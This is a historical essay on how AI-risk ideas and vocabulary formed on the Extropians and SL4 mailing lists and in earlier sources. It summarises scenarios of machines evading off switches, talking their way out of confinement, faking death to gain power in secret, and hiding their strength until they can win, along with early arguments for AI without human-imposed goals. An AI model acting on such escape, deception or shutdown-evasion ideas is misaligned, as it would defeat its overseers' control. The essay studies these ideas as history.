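# How AI risk concepts and categories formed in online futurist communities before 2005

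## The mailing lists and what survives of them

Research on AI risk deals with the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do to people, up to human extinction. Much of its vocabulary is older than the field. Between 1991 and 2004, a few thousand futurists argued on e-mail lists about what could go wrong with machines more intelligent than humans. They named and categorized the dangers, and researchers still use some of their terms. Most of this discussion took place on the Extropians list, which opened in 1991, and SL4, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Most of the evidence for who named what comes from the surviving posts, but about five years of posts are not publicly available.

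### The extropians and their list

Transhumanists think that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. The extropians were an early branch of transhumanism, mostly libertarian in politics and very optimistic about technology. Their leading writer was Max More, a philosopher and president of the Extropy Institute. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) presented extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking. He used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve, and an extropian was anyone who wanted to increase it.

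The movement began with a printed magazine, *Extropy*. According to Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed*, More and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow published the first issue in 1988, in just 50 copies. Its circle of readers led to the e-mail list in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, recalled that Perry Metzger started the list and very soon turned it over to others.

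A mailing list of this kind is an e-mail address with a program that forwards each subscriber's messages to all the others. By default, replies go to everyone too. Messages that share a subject line make up a thread. Subscribers could join several threads a day or read for years without posting.

New subscribers received a welcome message, which the list's manager reposted in October 1996 (McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). It covered topics including life extension, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and space colonization. Its reading list included Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, on molecular machines, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, on robots that match and pass human intelligence, so regulars could assume that others knew both arguments. Under the message's rules, the list was not a place to debate the basics, and anyone who argued for socialized medicine or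 a natural death at sixty could expect refutation and then silence. Newcomers also read about five principles, one of which was "Dynamic Optimism". A subscriber who thought the whole project dangerous therefore had reasons to keep quiet or leave, so a shortage of alarm in the posts is weak evidence about what readers privately feared.

Several regulars on the lists appear throughout this history. Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on cryptography, wrote in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) that he had joined in August 1991. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, promoted markets in which people bet on ideas, and The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) put him first among the extropian thinkers. Anders Sandberg was a Swedish neuroscientist. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was at Oxford by the time he produced version 2.1 of *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003)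 for the World Transhumanist Association. Yudkowsky was self-taught and still a teenager in the late 1990s. Goertzel was building an AI system called Webmind. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, later argued with Yudkowsky for years about how to give machines good goals.

AI was a small part of the discussion on the Extropians list. Subscribers sent 1,633 messages in August 2000, according to the archive's index page. The subject lines that month cover soy safety, gun laws, growth hormones, copyright and whether Yudkowsky should change his name, with an occasional one about AI, such as "How to build a Mind".

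### Superintelligence, Singularity, seed AI and takeoff

Posters seldom explained a few ideas on which the rest depended. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, so a program that only plays superb chess does not qualify. The Singularity is the predicted point at which minds beyond the human level make the future hard or impossible to foresee. People predict what others will do partly by imagining themselves in the same position, and that method fails for a mind that can think of things they cannot. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "Singularity" in this sense.

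A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and improve its own design. It can start well short of superintelligence. Programmers write a first version that can do some programming itself, and it rewrites part of its own code. The new version is a slightly better programmer, so it finds improvements that the old one missed, and the cycle repeats. In April 2000 someone on the Extropians list asked what good a human-level AI would be if it ran a million times slower than a person. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* that it would be very useful, because it could still rewrite its own source code, however slowly, and would run a lot faster on next year's hardware. On this view, the hard part is starting the cycle, and more speed will come with time and money.

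The lists never settled how quickly such a system would then improve. If each round of improvement makes the next one easier, the system might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence before people can react, which is called a hard takeoff. If each gain takes more effort than the last, or the system has to wait for new chips, money and experiments, the result is a soft takeoff, which is slow enough for people to notice mistakes.

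In October 2000, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky described Goertzel as expecting an AI that would grow in intelligence slowly and still work within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind. Failing that, he wanted Goertzel to agree that it made sense to overdesign for the fast case, presumably because precautions that hold in a fast rise should also hold in a slow one. Much in the later disputes depends on this disagreement, because a fast ("hard") takeoff leaves very little room for the laws and the trial and error that a slow ("soft") one allows.

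### How SL4 split off

People who wanted a narrower discussion than the one on the Extropians list set up their own lists. In September 1998 one subscriber started a list on the nature of superintelligence, and a reply, *Singularity mailing list* (1998), recommended another on practical ways to survive the Singularity. The following April, Yudkowsky (1999) used *LIST: Singularitarians* to announce a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He complained that the Extropians list had too little talk of what to do now and too many poor posts, and that the people talking had no resources. His charter excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, apart from brief citations.

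On SL4, by contrast, ethics was in scope from early on. By October 2000 Yudkowsky and Goertzel had traded comments there on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The list's name came from his scale of "Shock Levels", whose top level, 4, included the Singularity. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* Yudkowsky explained that nearly everyone used the scale to measure what fascinated a person, although he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. In his sense, a subscriber to SL4 should in principle have been able to discuss superintelligence calmly.

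No founding announcement for SL4 has turned up, but the list was running by 12 March 2000, the date of a message to it that Greg A (2000) quoted three weeks later. Moderation was tighter than on the parent list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over repeated discussion of the basics. That probably raised the quality of the posts, but it also made elementary doubts about the whole enterprise even less likely to be heard than on the Extropians list.

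### The archives

| List | Period | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians list, private years | 1991 to July 1996 | Fragments only |
| Extropians list, public years | July 1996 to about early 2003 | About 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors |
| Extropy-chat, its successor | Running by July 2004 | About 126,000 messages |
| SL4 | March 2000 or earlier to about 2011 | More than 21,000 messages |

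While the list was private, nobody could forward a post without its writer's permission. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, thought that publishing the old posts would require permission from "a ton of people", and concluded that anything of value in them was "essentially lost". More agreed that one purpose of the rule had been to let subscribers speak without their employers finding out. When More posted version 2.6 of his *Principles* (1996) on 25 July 1996, he noted that the list had moved to a new server and that messages were now appearing in an archive.

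Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, gives a different date, putting the change of server and the end of subscription fees a little over three years earlier, which means 1995. Burch may have misremembered, or the list may have moved twice. More's posts are better evidence for when the public record began, because he wrote them at the time. Some later readers have wrongly assumed that the privacy agreement covered everything before 1998. The archive contains posts from 1996 and 1997, and McFadzean's welcome message warned subscribers that their posts would be publicly accessible.

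It is less clear whether the early posts still exist. On 3 August 1996 More wrote in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (1996) that there was no archive for the first five years. Three weeks later, in *Extropians list archives* (1996), he said he had almost all of the posts from those years and was looking for volunteers to contact the writers. He probably meant in the first message that there was no public archive. The confusion lasted until at least June 1999, when another subscriber repeated that the early posts had not been archived and Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied in that thread that he held practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of others did too, but no public copy followed.

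A few fragments from the private list got out by other routes. In June 1994 James Wilson forwarded its statistics to Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. The private list had carried 24 messages between 23 May and 3 June. If that was typical, its traffic was far below the 1,600 messages a month of 2000. But Wilson was remarking on how quiet the list had become, so the period may have been unusual.

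For the public years, the main copies are the mirrors of both lists hosted by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who posted on both. The original Extropians site had barred search engines, so nobody could find those posts through Google until Dai made his copy. The figure of 130,000 messages is consistent with the archive. At August 2000's rate, reaching that total would take a little over six and a half years, from July 1996 to early 2003. A chat reminder from November 2002 (Astralos (2002), in *#Extropy Chat Reminder*) is number 116,863 in one mirror, roughly the number expected for that date.

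The length of the gap before the successor list is harder to establish. Subscribers remember technical trouble and then a fresh start on a new platform, and one estimate puts the gap between the two archives at about a year and a half. The message numbers suggest it was shorter. The Extropy Institute's *Newsletter* (2004), sent in mid-July, is number 7,567 in the new archive. At the old list's pace, that many messages would take four or five months, so the new list had started by about February 2004 unless it was much busier. Counting from the November 2002 reminder, the gap would then be at most fifteen months. Much of 2003 is still missing from the Extropians archives, which matters for the later argument over who first imagined a paperclip-making superintelligence.

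Individual dates need checking too. The folder for August 2000 contains messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, because the software accepted whatever date came with a message. The charter of the Singularitarians list dates its launch to "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", but that day was a Thursday. The covering post has 11 April, which was a Sunday. Message numbers on the SL4 mirror don't show the order in which messages were posted. Greg A's message from April 2000 is number 21,261, a higher number than that of Riikonen's February 2009 post, *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*, probably because somebody added the earliest messages last.

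### What a surviving post can date

With these precautions, a historian can recover the exact words somebody wrote, when they were sent, usually to the minute, and who answered. Quotations and personal copies fill some gaps in the archives. For instance, Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, pasted an SL4 message by Goertzel into an Extropians thread the day after Goertzel wrote it. Hibbard kept his own copy of an exchange with Yudkowsky (2006) that went to SL4 and three other lists.

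Much of the conversation took place outside the public archives. List rules required people to take personal quarrels to private e-mail, and the Singularitarians treated any post not marked public as semi-confidential. In *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (May 1998), More announced a second list, open only to Extropy Institute members, for discussing ideas in depth. People also used live chat, and by 2004 the SL4 chat room usually had a dozen or more people in it at any hour. An idea could circulate in these places for months before anyone put it in an archived post, and people who read without posting left no trace.

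The earliest surviving use of a phrase shows only that it originated by that date. In August 1996, for example, Finney was rereading some very old posts from the private list and noticed that an early version of More's principles had "Cooperative Diversity" in place of "Spontaneous Order". The public archive was then about two weeks old, so a search of it finds no use of "Cooperative Diversity" before July 1996, although More had used the phrase years earlier.

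The same caution applies to every AI term that first appears in the second half of 1996, because the previous five years of argument were stored on a few private disks. Printed issues of *Extropy* cover part of that period, and a LessWrong user who writes as Deku-shrub has pieced together most of the *Extropy* publications from 1988 to 1996. A term that seems new in the public posts may already appear in an older issue.

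## Dangers of machine intelligence named before 1996

Novelists and scientists had been describing dangerous machines for more than a century when the public archive of the Extropians list began in July 1996. Any claim that the lists came up with a new danger should therefore be checked against these earlier descriptions. The best guide to them is Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of ideas up to 1993. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research organization that Yudkowsky had co-founded, gave each old idea a modern label, but several of the labels fit the original texts badly.

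### Successors and servants

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pseudonym "Cellarius". The letter applied Darwin's theory to machinery. Butler argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them well, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Machines were becoming more powerful and better at regulating themselves, and he concluded that they would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

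Muehlhauser lists Butler's letter as an example of machine intelligence posing an existential risk, but the people in it don't die out. They become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and are "probably better off" for it, because machines need someone to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler concedes that machines might eventually reproduce without help, which would remove the reason for keeping people alive, but he doesn't pursue the point. Extinction came later, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill everyone except one man.

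In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), the danger comes from machines that obey their orders thoroughly, not from a rebellion. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Because almost anything a person does carries some risk of harm, the machines interfere in every part of life and lobotomize those who resist. They are working as designed, but the directive leaves out most of what people care about.

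Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, turned this into a general warning in a 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. He argued that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more likely they are to find out too late that it misread their goals. More careful instructions would only partly help, because people's own wishes are ambiguous. He saw the greatest danger in programs designed to make themselves more powerful. A small design error could lead such a program to put its own goals first, perhaps with good intentions, and he gave Williamson's story as an example. His afterword, written twelve years before the public archive begins, already contains much of the later worry about Friendly AI.

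### The intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might improve one another in a runaway process took shape over about fifteen years. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that simple automata can build only simpler ones. He argued that above a critical level of complexity, each generation can build a more capable one, and the process "can become explosive". But he was discussing complexity in general and drew no conclusion about danger.

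In a talk of about 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing predicted that machines would overtake people fairly soon after they started to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He expected that at some stage they would probably take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Butler recalled in the preface to the revised edition that the first part of the book he wrote was his 1863 newspaper letter. Scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking.

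In a lecture sponsored by IBM in December 1958, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, argued that once a machine is good enough, its owners can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow (Good, 1959, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*). Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he offered no method for doing so.

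Muehlhauser's timeline omits the next paragraph of the lecture, which matters at least as much for the later debates. Good doubted that any mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many superb ones. Good favored simulating AI on ordinary computers because early, limited successes would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The lecture thus raised the issue later debated as hard versus soft takeoff, and proposed a policy to address it, about forty years before SL4.

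The best-known version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

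That proviso assumes most of the control it is supposed to secure, because a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already under control in the most important respect. Good nevertheless kept proposing solutions of this kind. In 1982 he suggested that people might build the machine first and then ask it to settle the ethical questions that philosophers had failed to settle in 2,500 years.

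The 1965 paper also includes a half-joking estimate of the machine's worth. Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, so Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He admitted that he was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. In the same paper, which introduced the term "intelligence explosion", Good also raised concerns about the machines themselves, asking whether one could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one.

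A reader of the timeline complained that Muehlhauser had left out the skeptics, and Muehlhauser asked for one who had written before 1993. Good's paper includes a near example, B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone able to build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the money. He was assuming that going beyond human ability would add relatively little to the cost, and believers and doubters in a hard takeoff were still arguing about roughly that point in 2000.

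### Switches, locks and rules

In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good explained why this might not work. The machine could first recommend that its operators be well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. If anyone objected, it could have them ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The machine needs no physical force of its own before the robots arrive, because people carry out its advice. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

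Good wanted an association to study these dangers and hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. Nothing seems to have come of the proposal, and apparently no one cited the paper's discussion of superintelligence until 2012. Good was the first to make the argument about the off switch, but probably few people on the lists had read it. Some may have met a similar argument in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program spreads from computer to computer, improves its own intelligence, and fakes its death so that it can gain power in secret.

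List members knew the case against confinement in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and they argued over Vinge's wider thesis at length in 1998. Vinge presented the paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. It opens by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

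Vinge's discussion of safety responded to Drexler, who agreed that superhuman minds were coming and threatened the existing order. Drexler hoped to confine them with physical barriers or built-in rules while people examined their results and used what was safe. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. He argued that over some years of thinking, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to release. The argument assumes that somebody acts on the advice, but there would be no point in building the machine if nobody ever did.

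Vinge objected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the dangerous version. This argument is weaker than his argument about confinement, because it shows only that safe machines would be at a disadvantage and leaves open whether governments or a sufficiently large lead could protect them. Vinge thought governments could not, because a ban on unrestricted machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

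Vinge credited Good with the idea of runaway machine intelligence but said that Good had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". This is fair to the 1965 paper, the only one of Good's that Vinge cited, but not to Good himself, who had written about extermination in 1959 and about the off switch in 1970. Vinge called human extinction only one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. He wrote that minds equal to ours might serve as components of larger systems, and that some might be so narrowly dedicated that a person like them would now be put in a mental hospital.

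Good had imagined another bad ending, in which people died out and a complex, interesting society of machines carried on. If machines cannot be conscious, this would be a "zombie world", with no one left to experience it. Good gave it a value of zero, higher than that of the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery.

### Reasons to build it anyway

Few of these writers wanted to stop the development of intelligent machines. Good's 1965 paper begins by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Moravec argued for continuing more fully in *Mind Children* (1988). He agreed that machines only as clever as people would threaten human existence, since they would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he argued that a civilization that stood still would sooner or later be ended by a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding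 sun. A larger and more capable culture could detect and survive more of these disasters. Since the biggest ones are rare, he thought a culture that grew fast enough to keep ahead of them would have some chance of lasting forever.

The argument depends on what is supposed to survive. Moravec wrote of keeping "our culture" viable and regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would carry it on. On this view, a future without biological humans can still count as a success. The argument is much weaker for readers who care about the people now alive. Intelligent machines were expected within decades, but an asteroid of the kind Moravec had in mind might not come for millions of years, so there would be plenty of time to develop the machines slowly.

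Others thought rivalry between nations would force them to give machines control, whether or not anyone wanted it. In 1966 the writer Cade argued that if a government restricted the information it gave a superhuman machine, it would get worse advice, but if it didn't, it would in effect hand over the country. Since a nation run by such a machine would soon dominate the others, each would have to surrender control to a machine or be ruled by a country that had. Cade expected a single dictatorship over the Earth. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, has a similar plot, in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build the computers.

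### Gray goo and the single accident

The most detailed model of a technological catastrophe that the extropians inherited was about chemistry. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build things by putting atoms where their designers wanted them. An assembler that can build a copy of itself is a replicator. If each replicator took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In under two days the replicators would outweigh the Earth, if the raw materials held out.

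Replicators in a laboratory flask would run out of raw material, but outdoors the raw material includes every living thing. Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage, and that artificial bacteria could do more damage, faster. This became known as the gray goo problem. Drexler pointed out that the replicators need not be gray or gooey; the name was meant to convey that they could beat life in evolutionary competition and still be worthless. This is a good reply to the assumption that whatever replaces humanity must be an improvement.

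Engineers usually learn from failures such as collapsed bridges, but they could not learn from gray goo, because a single escaped replicator would be enough to kill everyone. Drexler proposed sealed laboratories and replicators with built-in limits, but these restrain only the people who choose to use them. To stop everyone else, Drexler wanted "active shields", automated defenses that would find and destroy dangerous replicators in the environment, much as white blood cells attack germs. A shield has to be in place before the first attack, and building it requires the same technology as the attack. On this reasoning, careful people had to develop the technology first, rather than abstain from it, and build the defense before anybody built the weapon.

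Much of the later argument about AI follows the same pattern, with a self-improving program in place of the replicator. In both cases, the danger grows from a small beginning faster than people can respond, and the proposed answer is for a responsible group to develop the technology first. The analogy is weakest on defense. Engineers can study a mindless replicator and design something to destroy it, but a defense against a superintelligence would probably have to be another superintelligence, and people would still have to solve the original problem of making one safe.

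Drexler's readers could hardly have missed the danger. In the foreword, Minsky called the book the best attempt so far to prepare people for what they might become if they persisted in making new technologies. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the book was also the first to discuss safeguards for molecular replicators, and members of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped found, debated regulation throughout the 1990s. Nanotechnology thus had roughly what Good had wanted for AI in 1970. Its advocates later regretted the publicity, and in 2004 University of Toronto Magazine reported that many people thought the association with gray goo unfair. Even so, Bostrom had put nanotechnology near the top of his list of existential risks in 2001.

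### First sources and later labels

The dates below are the earliest found so far, and earlier examples will probably turn up for some. Readers of Muehlhauser's timeline soon pointed to a hint of the intelligence explosion in something Good wrote in 1951. The labels need more caution than the dates. Muehlhauser described Good's zombie world as "pointless" optimization, which suggests a machine pursuing a worthless goal, but Good worried that nobody would be conscious. Likewise, the program in Ryan's novel protects itself and gathers resources because the plot requires it. Under the later theory of "convergent instrumental goals", machines with almost any goal would have reason to do the same, which is a much stronger claim.

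| Danger | First source found | Later label |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people as the dominant beings | Butler, 1863 | Existential risk (a poor fit) |
| Machines kill nearly everyone | Čapek, 1921 | Existential risk |
| Machines carry out a benevolent order too literally | Williamson, 1947 | Perverse instantiation |
| Machines design better machines in a runaway | Good, 1959 | Intelligence explosion |
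| The change comes too fast for people to adapt | Good, 1959 | Hard takeoff |
| Machines may suffer | Good, 1965 | AI welfare |
| National rivalry gives one machine control of the world | Cade and Jones, 1966 | Singleton |
| A machine gets around its off switch | Good, 1970 | Shutdown problem |
| Machines carry on without consciousness | Good, 1970 | "Pointless" optimization (a poor fit) |
| A machine hides its strength until it can win | Ryan, 1977 | Treacherous turn |
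| Escaped replicators consume the biosphere | Drexler, 1986 | Gray goo, later Freitas and Merkle's preferred "global ecophagy" |
| A confined machine talks its way out | Vinge, 1993 | AI boxing |

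## 1996 to 2000: what the Extropians list feared and did not fear

Most of these dangers had been in print for years when the public archive of the Extropians list opened in July 1996. Over the next four years, though, when subscribers debated superintelligence, they argued mainly about how soon it would come, how quickly it would grow and whether people could understand it, and less about whether it would harm anyone. Yudkowsky, who later made that last question his main subject, began by arguing that people should build a superintelligence as fast as they could and accept whatever followed.

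### Yudkowsky's early optimism

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then 17, announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the list (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). He described it as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and an explanation of why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

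Yudkowsky set out the reasoning more fully in 1998. He argued that nobody knows what is ultimately good, but a superintelligence would be better at finding out, more likely to be moved by the answer and better able to act on it. A person who wants to do good should therefore, in his view, help to create one and leave the rest to it. He admitted that this assumes moral questions have true answers, and that if morality is only a product of human evolution, he could be "suicidally wrong". He also warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, and that he would side with superintelligences over people if it came to a choice.

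Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, explained why he expected a machine to find the right goals by itself. He argued that an AI might start with some goals its programmers imposed and others it reached by reasoning, and that it would re-examine them all each time it redesigned itself. If an imposed goal dropped out, nothing would bring it back, because no argument supported it, whereas the AI could always rediscover a goal it had reached by reasoning. After enough redesigns, only the reasoned goals would be left. He thought this outcome was nearly certain, and gave an 85% chance that beyond some point it is completely certain, at least for AIs that people could design.

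The weak step is the assumption that the machine judges its goals by how well reasoning supports them. A machine that wants to win at chess will judge a redesign by whether the new version would win more games, and by that standard it should keep the goal. Yudkowsky eventually changed his mind, arguing on his website that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to preserve the motivations they started with, so the goals of the first such mind may determine the future. He now considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

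In 1998 Yudkowsky thought the one serious danger in AI was that people would try to control it. Programmers have to express an imposed goal in symbols, he argued, and the meaning of those symbols can change as the AI changes. An order to serve humans is no protection if "humans" can come to mean robots. He therefore wanted an AI with no imposed goals, only a provisional search for whatever is worth doing. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected the search to collapse and the machine to stop, whereas an AI with an imposed goal would carry on. He listed "imposing arbitrary coercions on AIs" alongside nuclear war and rogue nanotechnology as a way for a species to die out before its Singularity. Minsky had drawn a similar warning about misread goals from Williamson's story, but Yudkowsky concluded that people should not give the machine goals at all.

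### Infinite computer power in four years

In the same week of November 1996, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how fast machines could improve themselves. Hanson had suggested that each improvement might be so much harder than the last that smarter beings would take longer to get smarter still. Yudkowsky answered with a calculation that started from computer power doubling every two years. Once computers did the research, he argued, it would double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the computers experienced them. The first doubling would take two calendar years. The computers would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computer power would become infinite four years after computers matched human researchers.

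Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that it would keep doubling every two subjective years. Other subscribers argued about the hardware. Eugene Leitl thought chips were already close to their limits and that progress would have to wait for nanotechnology. Michael Lorrey only corrected the doubling time to eighteen months.

Hanson returned to the calculation in September 1998 with some evidence. He argued that if the doubling time depends on how much thought goes into computers, doubling the number of computer designers should halve the doubling time, and he doubted that anyone expected this. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace of hardware. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation as an illustration, not a technical argument. His real case depended on machines that think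 better, not only faster. He thought he could build a transhuman AI within five years if he had the computing power of one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that.

Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, pointed out that the loop already existed, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. So far it had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become an explosion. Yudkowsky based his estimate mostly on confidence in his own ability, which nobody else on the list could check.

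### The Vinge discussion of September 1998

These last posts belonged to a discussion of Vinge's ideas that ran from 6 to 19 September 1998. Hanson had tried to keep it to Vinge's own argument. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge had asked whether people could guide events if they could not avoid them. Hanson concentrated on two other claims, that progress would suddenly become far faster and that people would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people.

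Finney replied to the second claim by comparing people to insects. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large animals, and this simple model of humans works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches also do well around people without understanding them. Finney argued that people might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans correctly while missing nearly all of their mental life. Hanson went further, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, while people have language, logic and a theory of computation, which should let them grasp at least the general nature of a more capable mind.

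This dispute mattered for safety because anyone who names a danger is making a prediction. Bostrom argued in a comment on Vinge that year that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Sandberg had complained that people used "we cannot predict" to end discussions, much as believers use the will of God, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who did so. Finney's argument was enough to allow a discussion of dangers, but he did not draw that conclusion. His examples were mostly insects that thrive near people, and a correct prediction is not much help to insects whose habitat people are about to destroy.

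Hanson used economic arguments to question how fast progress would be. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. He also argued that a jump in intelligence would make some kinds of work cheaper and so raise output once, which is different from permanently raising its growth rate. Finney suggested that computers had been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference, but would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, growth at the current rate of computing would mean a doubling about every two years, which might not be what Vinge had in mind. That would still have been about ten times as fast as the world economy was growing.

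Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Scientists with human-level intelligence had not yet made themselves much smarter, and he saw no reason to expect more from AIs of the same ability. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Yudkowsky thought the doubt about whether human-level AIs could improve themselves was the best objection anyone had raised, and he answered it more carefully than he had answered Hanson in 1996. He distinguished an AI's computing power from its efficiency, which is how much intelligence it gets from that power. A smarter AI can improve its own efficiency, which makes it smarter still. If each round yields at least as much as the one before, the process runs away, and if the gains shrink, it stalls.

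Yudkowsky conceded that a self-improving AI could stall exactly at the human level, since all humans have ended up there. He thought an earlier stall was more likely, because people cannot rewrite their own brain circuits, so the human case is weak evidence about a machine that can. He expected a stall at the human level to last ten years at most. His argument modeled the disagreement, but neither man had a measurement that could settle it.

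Vinge joined the discussion on 16 September. He argued only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. He then sorted possible futures into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff based on many small connected systems. The second most likely was no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software. The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" were thus in use on the list by September 1998. Vinge's scheme divides futures by speed and has no separate category for human extinction.

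Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", because Vinge would not defend a claim specific enough to test. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody of the King James Bible in which the Singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". A mathematician sees it as unknowable, and an economist sees it as one more revolution at a reasonable pace.

### Bostrom on obedience and park benches

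Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, proposed a kind of philosophy "whose aim is prediction", so he had little sympathy for the idea that the future was unknowable. In December 1997 he wrote a version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper on when superintelligence would arrive, and he revised it in October 1998 (Bostrom, 1998). His definition of superintelligence requires wisdom and social ability as well as scientific talent. The revised paper explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things that no individual can.

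Most of Bostrom's paper is an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry around 100 signals a second, and each signal holds perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had reached 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with computer vision programs. If computers kept improving at the same rate, the fastest ones would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscience would explain enough about the brain to create the software in fifteen years. He thanked Finney, Hanson and Sandberg for comments on earlier versions.

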